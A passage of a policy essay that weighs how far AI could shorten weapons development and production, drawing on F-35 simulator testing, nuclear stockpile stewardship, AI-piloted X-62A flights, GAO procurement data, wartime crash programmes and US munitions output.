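The simulator was very late. The military originally scheduled it for 2017, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*, and the 64 trials should have finished in September 2020, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing*. Pilots did not finish them until 21 September 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) attributes the delays to technical problems and the pandemic. The last open-air trial took place in June 2021, so for more than two years the simulated trials were the only part of this round of operational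 testing left.

Much of the final work went into verification, validation and accreditation. Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation is good enough for a particular purpose. An F-35 committee accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, some in its model of the aircraft and others in its models of the battlefield and of friendly and enemy weapons. DOT&E judged that the testers had allowed for these well enough to go ahead. The simulator was ready six years late, and the pilots then flew all 64 trials in at most three weeks.

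The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, a month after DOT&E published its test report. By then, manufacturers had built more than 900 F-35s under what was officially low-rate production, so the delay did not keep the aircraft from the armed forces.

Engineers also have to update a simulator whenever the weapon changes. The long effort to accredit the F-35's simulator delayed preparations for testing the aircraft's next set of upgrades, as did licensing problems with the aircraft model. AI programmers could probably have fixed many of the 65 deficiencies in days. Checking the models of enemy missiles would have been harder, because engineers have intelligence reports on those missiles but few direct measurements.

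### Nuclear warheads without nuclear tests

US nuclear warheads are the best evidence that a state can rely on a weapon without testing it fully. The United States has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, the last on 23 September 1992, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. It has observed a moratorium since then, which GAO says depends on a continuing assessment that the country does not need explosive tests to keep its warheads safe and effective.

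The US weapons laboratories have replaced full nuclear tests with supercomputer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, an approach known as stockpile stewardship. Each year, the heads of the laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces use the results to certify that the warheads are reliable.

President Trump put the policy in question on 29 October 2025, when he ordered a return to nuclear testing without specifying what kind. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he expected "noncritical explosions", which test the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Official Signals No US Nuclear Test Blasts Planned For Now* (2025). Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a senior State Department official told senators that nobody had decided what a testing programme would look like,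 but he did not rule out underground explosions.

That same month, the nominee to command US nuclear forces said he saw no need for warhead tests (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). In May, Wright told the Senate that the laboratories had again certified the stockpile and that there was no technical need for explosive tests, though the president might want one for other reasons.

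The United States has relied on its nuclear warheads for more than thirty years without testing one in a nuclear explosion. But these warheads date from the era of explosive testing. Scientists mainly have to judge whether ageing or replacement parts have changed a weapon that used to work, so they simulate conditions close to those measured in past tests. A state that used AI to design a radically new weapon would have no comparable test data.

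The archive of past test data is itself a military asset. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out about half of all nuclear tests in history, so it has the most to lose from a new round.

Simulation has not ended physical testing either. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, told the Senate that it carries out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. The United States has not detonated a warhead since 1992, so the certifications are still predictions that nobody has checked in the most direct way, though they may well be right.

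The agency is also now more concerned with production than with certification. Testifying to the House in April, Williams (2026) emphasised restoring the capacity to make warhead materials and components, and asked for $27.4 billion for weapons work. Slow production can still delay new weapons even where simulation has replaced nuclear explosive tests.

### AI pilots that learned in a simulator

Engineers can test software in flight much more often than they can test a missile, because the aircraft comes back. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight organised by DARPA. In December 2022, agents from the same programme flew a real aircraft, the heavily modified F-16 known as the X-62A, with a safety pilot on board.

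The agents' skills mostly transferred from simulation to live flight. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems in the first flights, though the agents' performance showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA also saved a year or more by skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft. It credited this saving to the X-62A, which can imitate other aircraft and has safety systems for trying out unproven software, so the saving came from better test equipment rather than better simulation.

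The engineers still changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. That averages about 5,000 lines per flight, though some changes were probably planned improvements rather than corrections. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers updating the software overnight and flying it the next morning. For some of the December flights, they did this within hours.

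In September 2023, an AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. The AI broke none of the training rules, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. But the head of the Air Force's test pilot school said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify this kind of learned software for systems that keep an aircraft flying. An air force that wanted to put the AI into service then would also have had to develop a way to approve it.

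In a 2025 project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and students at the school trained agents to dodge missiles. The engineers started with simplified simulations rather than one very accurate one, and varied the conditions at random, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range the agents had practised on. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A over about six flights.

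Aerospace America reports that the agents mostly behaved as expected, but in one case the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The incoming missiles existed only in software, so the flights tested the model of the aircraft but not the model of the missile. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that engineers could also recreate what an agent had done in the air, find the cause and send a new version to the aircraft within hours.

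*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A had not yet used real sensors or faced jamming or uncooperative opponents. The sensor gap has since narrowed. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, in which the AI used data from an operational sensor to find a live T-38 training jet. An enemy fighter that jammed the sensor and tried to escape would be a much harder target.

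These results are impressive, and they came quickly once the aircraft was ready. But air forces have flown this type of aircraft since the 1970s, so the engineers had an unusual amount of data for their models, which they would not have for a hypersonic glider.

A simulation can be useful even when it is wrong. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an AI that was trained in a simulator to steer an aircraft towards a target and succeeded in real flights. After those flights, the team found an error in the simulator's physics. In the corrected simulator, the AI performed only slightly worse. A controller that keeps correcting its course can tolerate some errors in its training, so engineers may not need perfect simulators. But the successful flights had not revealed the error, so a few good flights are weak evidence that a simulator is right. Engineers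 who relied on this one for a very different aircraft might have been misled.

### Few weapons programmes test a full digital prototype

Most US weapons programmes have hardly tried to replace tests with simulation. GAO found in 2026 that only four of 48 programmes were testing, or planned to test, a digital prototype of the whole weapon in a simulated operational environment. The four were the FLRAA assault aircraft, the Navy's MQ-25 drone, a radar jammer and a group of missile-warning satellites.

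By comparison, at least 30 of 41 programmes had tested or planned to test a complete physical prototype under operational conditions. GAO left out seven programmes, six of them because their equipment works in space, where such tests are difficult. Digital prototypes are therefore well suited to satellites, yet only one of the four is a space programme.

More worryingly, only five of the 41 planned to connect the physical prototype to a digital twin or digital thread that met GAO's standard. Without that connection, engineers can still copy test results into their models by hand, but they are likely to do so later and less completely. They then get less validation from each expensive test, so they start the next weapon with less reliable models. One of the five is the Army's planned infantry vehicle, the XM30, whose officials intend to feed all physical test data into its digital twin.

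GAO's figures mean that a state which suddenly acquired AGI would have few validated models of complete weapons ready to use. The AI would have to build many of these models from scattered test records. GAO counted what programmes do and plan, so its figures do not show that digital testing fails.

### Could AI improve simulators much faster?

AI would probably improve simulators much faster than the F-35's history suggests, because much of the work is writing software, finding errors in it and comparing its output with old test data, and thousands of AI programmers could do this at once. More computing power has already made it practical to run far more simulations. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* reports that, for Have Remy, billions of simulated engagements ran overnight, which would once have taken years.

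AI could also learn more from each physical test. It might maintain fifty models of a missile, find the flight for which their predictions differed most, and ask engineers to fly that one next. It could then discard the models whose predictions were wrong. Human engineers already plan tests to distinguish between models, but they cannot maintain nearly as many.

Weather forecasting shows how much AI can improve on conventional simulation. Forecasters spent decades refining simulations of the atmosphere. In 2023, Google DeepMind published GraphCast, an AI model trained on about forty years of weather data. It beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers compared, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Airflow around a missile obeys closely related equations, so a similar improvement in weapons simulation is quite possible.

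But GraphCast learned from a huge number of measurements, and forecasters can compare its predictions with real weather every day. Makers of a new hypersonic missile may get only seven flights a year. The successes in this field have all come after much data had been collected, from forty years of weather, a thousand nuclear tests and decades of F-16 flights. An AI might calculate some properties of an unmeasured material from basic physics. But an exact calculation for a missile nose that is cracking and burning in flight is far too large for any computer, so engineers would have to use approximations and check them by experiment.

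Many of those experiments could be quick, since an automated laboratory might heat thousands of small samples in a few weeks. But they would not show effects that appear only in the complete missile, or how an enemy would behave when trying to defeat it. AI-improved simulation could therefore replace many of the later flights that confirm a design, but far fewer of the first flights of something new.

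Simulation may save more time by finding faults early than by reducing the number of flights needed to prove that a weapon works. In the earlier example, engineers needed 20 months to remove a missile's five hidden faults one after another. If a simulation exposed three of them before anyone built a prototype, removing the other two would take eight months. If AI also cut diagnosis and design to a week per fault, removing those two would take about four and a half months. But a simulation could have found the Mark 14 torpedo's jammed firing pin only if it had included how the pin bent in a head-on impact, which the Navy learned by dropping torpedoes onto steel plates from a crane.

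## How much of the delay is procurement rules and how much is physical

Even if a simulation catches most of a missile's faults before anyone builds it, officials have to agree on what the missile must do, legislators have to fund it, and review boards have to approve each stage. A government that feared for its survival could cancel many of these steps within days. Delay therefore protects rivals only if enough of the usual 12 years would remain after those steps were cancelled.

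### Where the 12 years come from

The figure comes from GAO's July 2026 assessment of 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapons programmes, which drew on cost and schedule data, a questionnaire sent to 72 of the programmes, and interviews with officials. The average applies to the 75 programmes that the Pentagon classes as major, and measures the time from a programme's start to initial operational capability. The 43 that have reached that point took 11 years on average. Another 17 are expected to take about 12 years and five months, and the other 15 have either no date or a classified one.

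The average delivery time is probably still rising. GAO put it at almost 12 years in the previous assessment, and this year's figure leaves out six programmes that have no current delivery date. Eight others postponed tests or production reviews in the past year without postponing delivery, so their delivery dates will probably slip. But the average includes submarines and aircraft carriers, so it is a poor guide to how long a small missile would take.

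### What causes the delay

GAO blames much of the delay on what it calls linear development. Officials fix a weapon's requirements, cost and schedule years before engineers know what they can build. Hardware and software teams then work separately through a series of milestones. By the time the weapon meets its requirements, it may be obsolete. The successful companies that GAO studied revisit their plans for each product at least every six months and drop any technology that isn't ready.

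Budgeting makes this worse. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report on waste, reports that the Pentagon has to secure money years ahead, before anyone fully understands whether a programme makes sense. Programme managers then hurry to commit the money so they don't lose it to another programme. Budgets also arrive late. "If you can't get a budget on time, you can't write a contract," said General C.Q. Brown, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as quoted by The Cipher Brief.

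These habits can waste many years even when there is little hardware to build. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a mostly software system for controlling GPS satellites, and cancelled it in April 2026. In 2019, GAO found that the programme was neglecting user feedback, which left it with a growing list of unsolved problems.

Rushing can also cause delays. The US Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates before finishing the basic design. After years of trouble with the design, it cut the planned fleet from 20 ships to two and is now reviewing those two. A stricter rule about finishing the design before ordering would have saved time.

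The table below separates the causes of delay that a government could suspend from those it could not. The division is approximate and does not come from GAO.

| Cause of delay | Could a government suspend it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements fixed years ahead | Yes, by order | Deciding what the weapon is for |
| Late or rigid budgets | Yes, if legislators agree | Finding the money |
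| Stages in strict sequence | Mostly | Faults that appear after production starts |
| Immature technology | No | Research and experiments |
| Failed tests | No | Diagnosis, repair and another test |
| Too few factories, parts or skilled workers | No | Building, buying and training |

The Pentagon has already tried relaxing some of its rules. Programmes on its "middle tier" pathway skip the usual process for approving requirements and are supposed to finish within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered this pathway between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies, which for most weapons means nobody had shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Some had hardly been developed beyond the laboratory. Of eight such programmes still on the pathway, seven need more development before they can deliver anything the forces can use. GAO has recommended that middle-tier programmes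 start only with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

The F-15EX fighter used mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years on the same pathway. The comparison is not fair, because the F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. But the pathway's record suggests that waiving paperwork saves a lot of time only when the technology already works.

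### Weapons built in a hurry

Crash programmes give a better idea of how fast a government can go when it is frightened.

| Weapon | Start | First working example | In useful numbers | What the government skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-51 Mustang fighter | May 1940 | October 1940 | 1942, or early 1944 with the Merlin engine | Testing a prototype before ordering 320 aircraft |
| Polaris missile and submarine | December 1956 | April 1959 | November 1960 to early 1961 | A new submarine design and the full planned range |
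| Ukraine's small attack drones | 2022 | 2022 | Late 2023 to 2024 | Formal requirements and most testing away from the front |

Britain badly needed fighters when it ordered the Mustang from North American Aviation, a US company. The company finished the first airframe 102 days after the contract but had to wait for the engine, so the aircraft first flew after 149 days. The British air force began using Mustangs in combat in May 1942, two years after the contract. The version with the Merlin engine, which could escort bombers deep into Germany, did not enter combat until December 1943.

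Some of those three and a half years went by because nobody had tried the right engine. The Merlin already existed in 1940, but Rolls-Royce began planning to fit it only after one of its test pilots flew a Mustang in April 1942. The first converted aircraft flew less than six months later. An AI designer might well have suggested the Merlin at the start, which could have saved up to two years. But in 1940 Britain needed its Merlins for Spitfires and Hurricanes, so it might have had none to spare.

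Lockheed was nearly as quick with the XP-80, an early US jet fighter. It delivered the prototype in 143 days in 1943, but the air intakes collapsed in a ground test and damaged the engine. Lockheed waited almost two months for a replacement from Britain, so the aircraft first flew in January 1944. The production version needed a larger airframe and a more powerful engine. A few reached Europe before the war ended there, but none met an enemy aircraft. Almost two years after Lockheed began work, the Air Forces still had no useful force of jets.

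Polaris, the first US ballistic missile for submarines, was one of the most complex weapons of its time. It needed a solid-fuel motor, a small nuclear warhead, a way to launch underwater, and a navigation system that could continuously track the submarine's position. The Navy originally planned to have it ready in 1963. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Navy moved the date to 1960 and accepted a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500. It saved more time by adding a 40-metre missile section to an attack submarine already under construction. The first submarine went on patrol with 16 missiles in November 1960, less than four years after the programme began, and the Navy had commissioned five such submarines by March 1961.

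### Why the simplest weapons are fastest

Ukraine's small attack drones reached the front much sooner. Volunteers and soldiers built them from racing-drone parts, and pilots wearing video goggles steer them into targets. A typical one costs about $500. Ukrainian officials said the country made more than two million drones of all kinds in 2024 and aimed to make about four million in 2025.

Makers and soldiers change the drones every few weeks. When Russian jammers block one radio frequency, a unit reports it, a workshop fits a different radio or antenna, and the unit tries the new version in combat. This is possible because the parts are already on sale, the maker can speak directly to the user, and a failed flight costs little. Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 flights without a failure, which would use up about $30,000 worth of drones, compared with $885 million worth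 of Dark Eagle missiles.

The changes made to drones within weeks are usually a new radio or a software update. Larger changes take longer. In 2024, Russia began using drones guided by a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. Ukraine fielded large numbers of its own only in 2025, partly because it had to find enough fibre. These drones fly a few tens of kilometres at most, so their rapid improvement is weak evidence of how fast a state could develop a missile defence or a way to find submarines.

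### Could modern weapons match the older times?

Modern aircraft are harder to develop than the Mustang was because engineers have to make radar, radios, weapons and millions of lines of software work together, and a change to one part can disturb the others. Wartime governments also accepted risks that no peacetime air force would. The US Army Air Forces lost almost 15,000 people in flying accidents inside the United States during the Second World War. Two well-known pilots, including Richard Bong, the top American fighter ace, died in P-80 accidents involving the fuel pump.

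Uncrewed aircraft let a government take such risks without endangering pilots. The best current example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a US jet that flies itself alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force signed contracts with General Atomics and Anduril in April 2024. The General Atomics aircraft first flew in August 2025, about 15 months after its contract, and Anduril's followed in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*.

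The Air Force ordered production of both the General Atomics and Anduril aircraft on 17 June 2026, four months early and 26 months after the contracts were awarded, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports. A General Atomics prototype had crashed shortly after take-off that April, and the company's test flights stopped for about six weeks before resuming with a software fix. Anduril had spent two years developing its production methods alongside the design, and had built prototypes with the tools it planned to use in the factory.

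The Air Force buys the flight software separately from the aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, three companies are competing to supply it, and the Air Force will choose one by summer 2027. The winner's software must be good enough for initial operational capability by then, a little over three years after the 2024 contracts. The Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000.

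Money may limit the CCA more than factory capacity does. General Atomics says it is on track to deliver six aircraft a month, or 72 a year, and is paying for production itself while government funding plans "mature" (Stassis 2026, *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base*). The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027. The price is classified, but the Air Force's goal is less than about $30 million each, and at $30 million the request would buy 33. A frightened government could close this gap by spending more.

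The CCA is easier to develop than a new crewed fighter, and General Atomics could build on years of earlier work. Still, if the schedule holds, the CCA will be good evidence that a modern military can develop a moderately complex weapon about as quickly as the US Navy developed Polaris.

### How short the delay could get

Polaris took just under four years, and the Air Force will have taken roughly six to get 150 CCAs. A reasonable guess is that a rich, determined state could field a complex weapon in four to six years if its main technologies already worked. The average US programme takes 12 years to deliver its first unit, so such a state could cut that time by at least half without AI.

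This guess is probably optimistic, because people remember the crash programmes that succeeded. It also doesn't apply to weapons that depend on unproven physics or materials, such as the Navy's rail gun, whose barrel would have worn out even if procurement rules had been waived.

AI would shorten the remaining time further. Suppose a crash programme takes five years, two for thinking and three for physical work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the programme takes 3.2 years. If better machines and test equipment also double the speed of the physical work, it takes 1.7. The earlier calculation for the imaginary missile gave 7.5 and 4 years because it kept the ordinary schedule. The premise that the delay is physical is therefore only about half true for weapons built from proven technologies, and a rival that counted on having 12 years might have three.

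### The 2025 reform

In November 2025 the Pentagon issued its Acquisition Transformation Strategy, which is meant to put weapons buying on a wartime footing. The strategy groups related weapons into portfolios, so that one official can move effort between them, and adapts test plans to the size and type of programme. The Pentagon is also looking for a new way to build, test and deliver the whole set of sensors, communications and weapons needed to hit a target (a "kill chain") within 24 months of a request. This approach would rely on commercial products, so it is more like Ukraine's method than Polaris.

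By late 2026 the clearest results were faster decisions. An Army official claimed in October that decisions about requirements, which used to take months, now take days and sometimes hours, according to MeriTalk's *Army Reports Record Enterprise Contracting Amid Acquisition Overhaul*. Another Army official, Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, said that during the US operation Epic Fury his team signed agreements for new capabilities within seven days of hearing about a need.

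If these claims are right, the first row of the table of causes can shrink to almost nothing. But the officials were describing their own work, and signing an agreement is only the first step in producing a weapon. The early CCA order is not clear evidence for the reform either, because the programme was already well advanced when the reform began. Outside reviewers are more doubtful. AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has resisted lasting change through repeated reforms, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, warns that the armed services' reforms of requirements and portfolios may miss their goals. A year is too short to tell whether weapons will arrive sooner.

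### Would a leading state drop the rules?

People who expect a decisive AI advantage can reply that peacetime reforms are a poor guide, because a government convinced that it had a brief lead might act as Britain did in 1940 or the United States did after Sputnik. Lozano's seven-day agreements suggest that parts of the US system can already act this way.

However, those governments hurried because they thought they were in danger or falling behind. A state well ahead in AI may feel less urgency than its rivals, who would have good reason to start crash programmes. To hurry as well, the leader would have to fear losing its lead and be sure that its AI was good enough to justify the expense.

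That certainty may be hard to get. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with senior figures in US national security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought that leaders had enough information but suffered from "a visceral belief gap". A dramatic demonstration, such as a successful cyber attack, might close that gap overnight, but it would also alarm rivals.

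Faster research could also create a new kind of delay. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in detecting submarines tenfold. The United States would still be building its Columbia-class submarines, which it designed for a much slower contest. A government in that position has to decide when to stop improving a weapon and start making it. If it waits for the next design, it has nothing to use, and if it changes the weapon during production, it has to restart some of the tests. Fielding a basic version and improving it later would help, though a submarine's hull is much harder to change than its software.

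### Learning to use a new weapon

Other strategists think the slowest part is the organisation receiving the weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who gains from a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to change to use it well. Changing is often harder than finding the money, because officers may have to give up the units and skills that made their careers. The inventor may not gain the most, as the British navy found with aircraft carriers.

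Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared a military that cannot absorb new technology to someone sitting in front of a feast with a jaw that is "wired shut". If he is right, a state with superhuman designers could have many excellent weapons that its forces used badly.

Some new weapons take longer to learn to use than others. A pilot can learn to fire a better missile from the same aircraft in weeks, but an air force that wants pilots to command groups of uncrewed jets has to invent new tactics. Some of that work can start before the weapon is ready. In July 2026, airmen at a Nevada base practised operating Anduril's prototype uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, and began working out tactics for it. In October, an F-22 pilot gave one of the jets broad instructions in flight and left it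 to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The test involved one pilot and one uncrewed jet in simulated combat, and took place nearly a year after the aircraft first flew.

War speeds up adoption because soldiers can see what works. Even so, Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones only in 2024, two years after its soldiers began improvising them. AI could help by running millions of simulated battles to find good tactics, but commanders would still have to trust the results enough to reorganise their forces. Slow adoption therefore seems more likely to limit what the first new weapons achieve than to delay their arrival by many years.

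### When skipped tests return as failures

A state that rushes also fields weapons with faults it didn't find. One of the worst was in the warhead of the Polaris missile. Its designers worried that an accident might set it off, so they put a wire inside that a motor had to pull out before the warhead could explode. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, which made the design harder to check. The wire tended to become brittle and break, leaving the warhead useless. In 1966 officials believed that as many as three quarters of one version of the warhead might be defective.

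Polaris probably deterred the Soviet Union without ever being fired in a war, because Soviet leaders could not count on its warheads failing. A rushed weapon can therefore deter an enemy even when it works badly. It is much less useful for a surprise attack meant to destroy every enemy launcher, because each failure leaves the victim something to retaliate with.

Militaries can tolerate far more failures from cheap weapons. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. They also estimated that drones accounted for about two thirds of the Russian equipment Ukraine was damaging or destroying. Ukraine could accept the failures because it had huge numbers of drones and could launch another within minutes. A state that skips tests on an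 expensive missile also needs spares to make up for failures, but it may have only a handful.

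## How fast weapons can be made in quantity

The United States has spent more than four years trying to make more of the weapons it already had. Its record gives a good idea of how fast factory output rises when AI does little of the work.

### Four years of trying to make more shells

A 155 mm artillery shell is a steel body filled with explosive, and the basic design dates from the Second World War. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army was getting about 14,000 a month. It aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. The Department of War Inspector General found in *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) that output had reached only 36,000 a month by March 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). The Army confirmed in July that the rate had not changed, according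 to CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026).

The Army's plan meant doubling output about every 15 months. It actually took about three years per doubling.

One set of plants makes the steel bodies of shells, and another fills them with explosive. The supply of bodies limits production. The Army hopes to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, far more than the number of bodies it now gets.

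| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The last column adds up to 46,000, more than the overall rate of 36,000, and Breaking Defense does not explain the difference.

The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million and opened in 2024. The Army had advertised its "high levels of automation", according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). To save time, the contractor bought equipment designed for an older shell and tried to adapt it to the current one. The Army knew this was risky but agreed because the equipment was available. By March 2026 the plant had made no shell bodies that met the contract's specifications. An AI engineer might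 have noticed the mismatch before anyone signed the contract, but the plant still shows that an automated factory may not work when it opens.

The German arms company Rheinmetall did better, building a shell plant in 15 months and opening it in August 2025, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026). It expects to make 140,000 shells there in 2026 and to reach 350,000 a year in 2027, or about 29,000 a month, which is almost exactly what Mesquite was meant to make. Even if Rheinmetall keeps to this plan, the plant will have taken roughly three years from the start of construction to full output.

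Shells also need explosive, and the United States stopped making TNT in 1986. The Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky in late 2024 and expects it to open in 2028. Firing more shells wears out more gun barrels, which the Army makes at a single arsenal in New York. In October 2026 the Army was looking for companies that could make up to ten more barrels a month within three years, according to Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026). In 2024 Ukraine alone needed more than 30 barrels a month for one type of gun.

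New designs can be much slower to produce than old ones, and a decisive weapon would be a new design. *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that the contractor has delivered only 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026.

### Why one missile doubled and another stalled

Missiles are more complicated than shells, but their output did not always rise more slowly. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four missiles the United States sent to Ukraine.

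| Missile | Change in output, 2022–2024 | Before the war |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot interceptor | More than doubled | The Army had bought over 1,000, and the maker was already expanding its factory |
| GMLRS, a guided rocket | Up 40% | The Army and foreign buyers had bought over 26,000 in five years |
| Javelin, an anti-tank missile | Up 14% | Production was barely active |
| Stinger, an anti-aircraft missile | Stalled | The US had bought none for 18 years |

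Of the four missiles, the most advanced improved most. Loidolt attributes the difference to orders placed before the war, which had kept suppliers in business and exposed their problems early. Four missiles are a small sample, but the details support his conclusion.

The Stinger was the worst case. The Pentagon ordered replacements within 20 days of receiving the money, but the maker could no longer buy some parts for the seeker and had to redesign them. Most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired, and rocket motors were scarce. The Pentagon and the maker expected deliveries no earlier than mid-2026, four years after the order.

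Rocket motors held back the other three missiles as well. By one estimate, the motors' makers depend on about 1,000 smaller suppliers, and hardly anyone outside the military buys the motors in large numbers. A study from the 2010s looked at the critical parts that suppliers further down the chain make for 35 munitions. It found that 98% of these parts each came from a single source, so one failing company can stop production of several missiles at once.

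### Interceptors after the war with Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used up interceptors much faster than its factories could replace them. According to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, estimated that the military had about 2,200 modern Patriot interceptors before the war and may have fired as many as 67% of them. That would be almost 1,500, or about two and a half years of production at the current rate of roughly 600 a year. Estimates of how many were fired vary widely, partly because the true figures are secret.

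The Pentagon has since signed very large contracts. The makers plan to raise output of PAC-3 interceptors from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, and of THAAD, which intercepts missiles at higher altitudes, from 96 a year to 400. PAC-3 output would double every two and a half years or slightly less, faster than the Army managed with shells. CSIS expects stocks to take at least three years to recover.

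Rocket motors are again the biggest constraint, according to Gulf News, although the PAC-3 now has a second motor supplier. Money is less of a constraint than it was, since the PAC-3 contract alone is worth $58.6 billion, but poor planning can still waste it. *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that a November 2026 GAO study found the Pentagon has no overall plan connecting production and funding to the number of munitions it needs.

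AI could help with several of these problems fairly soon. It could redesign a Stinger seeker around parts that are still on sale, or identify which of a thousand suppliers is about to run late. It could also guide new workers through jobs that only retired workers know how to do. However, someone would still have to build the plants that forge shells and cast rocket motors.

### AI-directed workers, then robots

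Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think AI could do far more than repair today's supply chains. In their 2025 research note for Forethought, they describe three stages of an "industrial explosion".

In the first, AI directs human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them, while other AIs reorganised whole factories. In the second, robots do the physical work, including making more robots. In the third, tiny machines build things from the scale of atoms up. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that such machines might eventually double in number within days or weeks, mainly because some small animals can. Nobody has built such machines, so this estimate is little help in judging how soon a state could have more missiles.

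The first stage needs no new robots, so it could start earliest. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Each worker becomes about as productive as the best | 2 |
| Each firm becomes about as well run as the best | 3 |
| Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to manual work | 2 |
| **Combined** | **12, rounded to about 10** |

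The tenfold figure comes from a note that its writers call rough, and it looks too high for weapons in the short run. Top firms are more productive partly because they own better machines, which AI advice can't supply. At the Scranton plant, the shortfall came from trouble upgrading the equipment. The factors behind the figure may also overlap, since having productive workers is part of being a well-run firm. Making ten times as many shells would also take ten times as much steel and explosive.

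Some of the gain is still realistic, because many factories run only one shift a day and extra workers could keep the same machines running at night. A two- or threefold increase within a year or two seems plausible where materials are available, which would beat the Army's record with shells.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots would take to double in number. US manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their machines and buildings, so they would need about two years to produce equipment of equal value. Running factories day and night under better direction could cut this to about a year. Their note puts the first doubling time at around a year in one place and "a few years" in another. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

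### An economy that builds its own workers

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tests this idea with much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder argues that industry grows slowly today because nobody can manufacture workers, and extra factories are useless without people to run them. If robots could do all the work, the economy could make its own workforce along with everything else.

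His calculation has four steps.

1. Every five years, the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom. Government economists use the answers to work out, for example, how much electricity and ore goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder uses the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries.
2. He adds the machines and buildings that each industry needs, and the rate at which they wear out.
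3. He replaces all human workers with robots and computers but leaves production methods as they were in 2017.
4. He assumes that the economy reinvests all its output, then finds the mix of industries that grows fastest.

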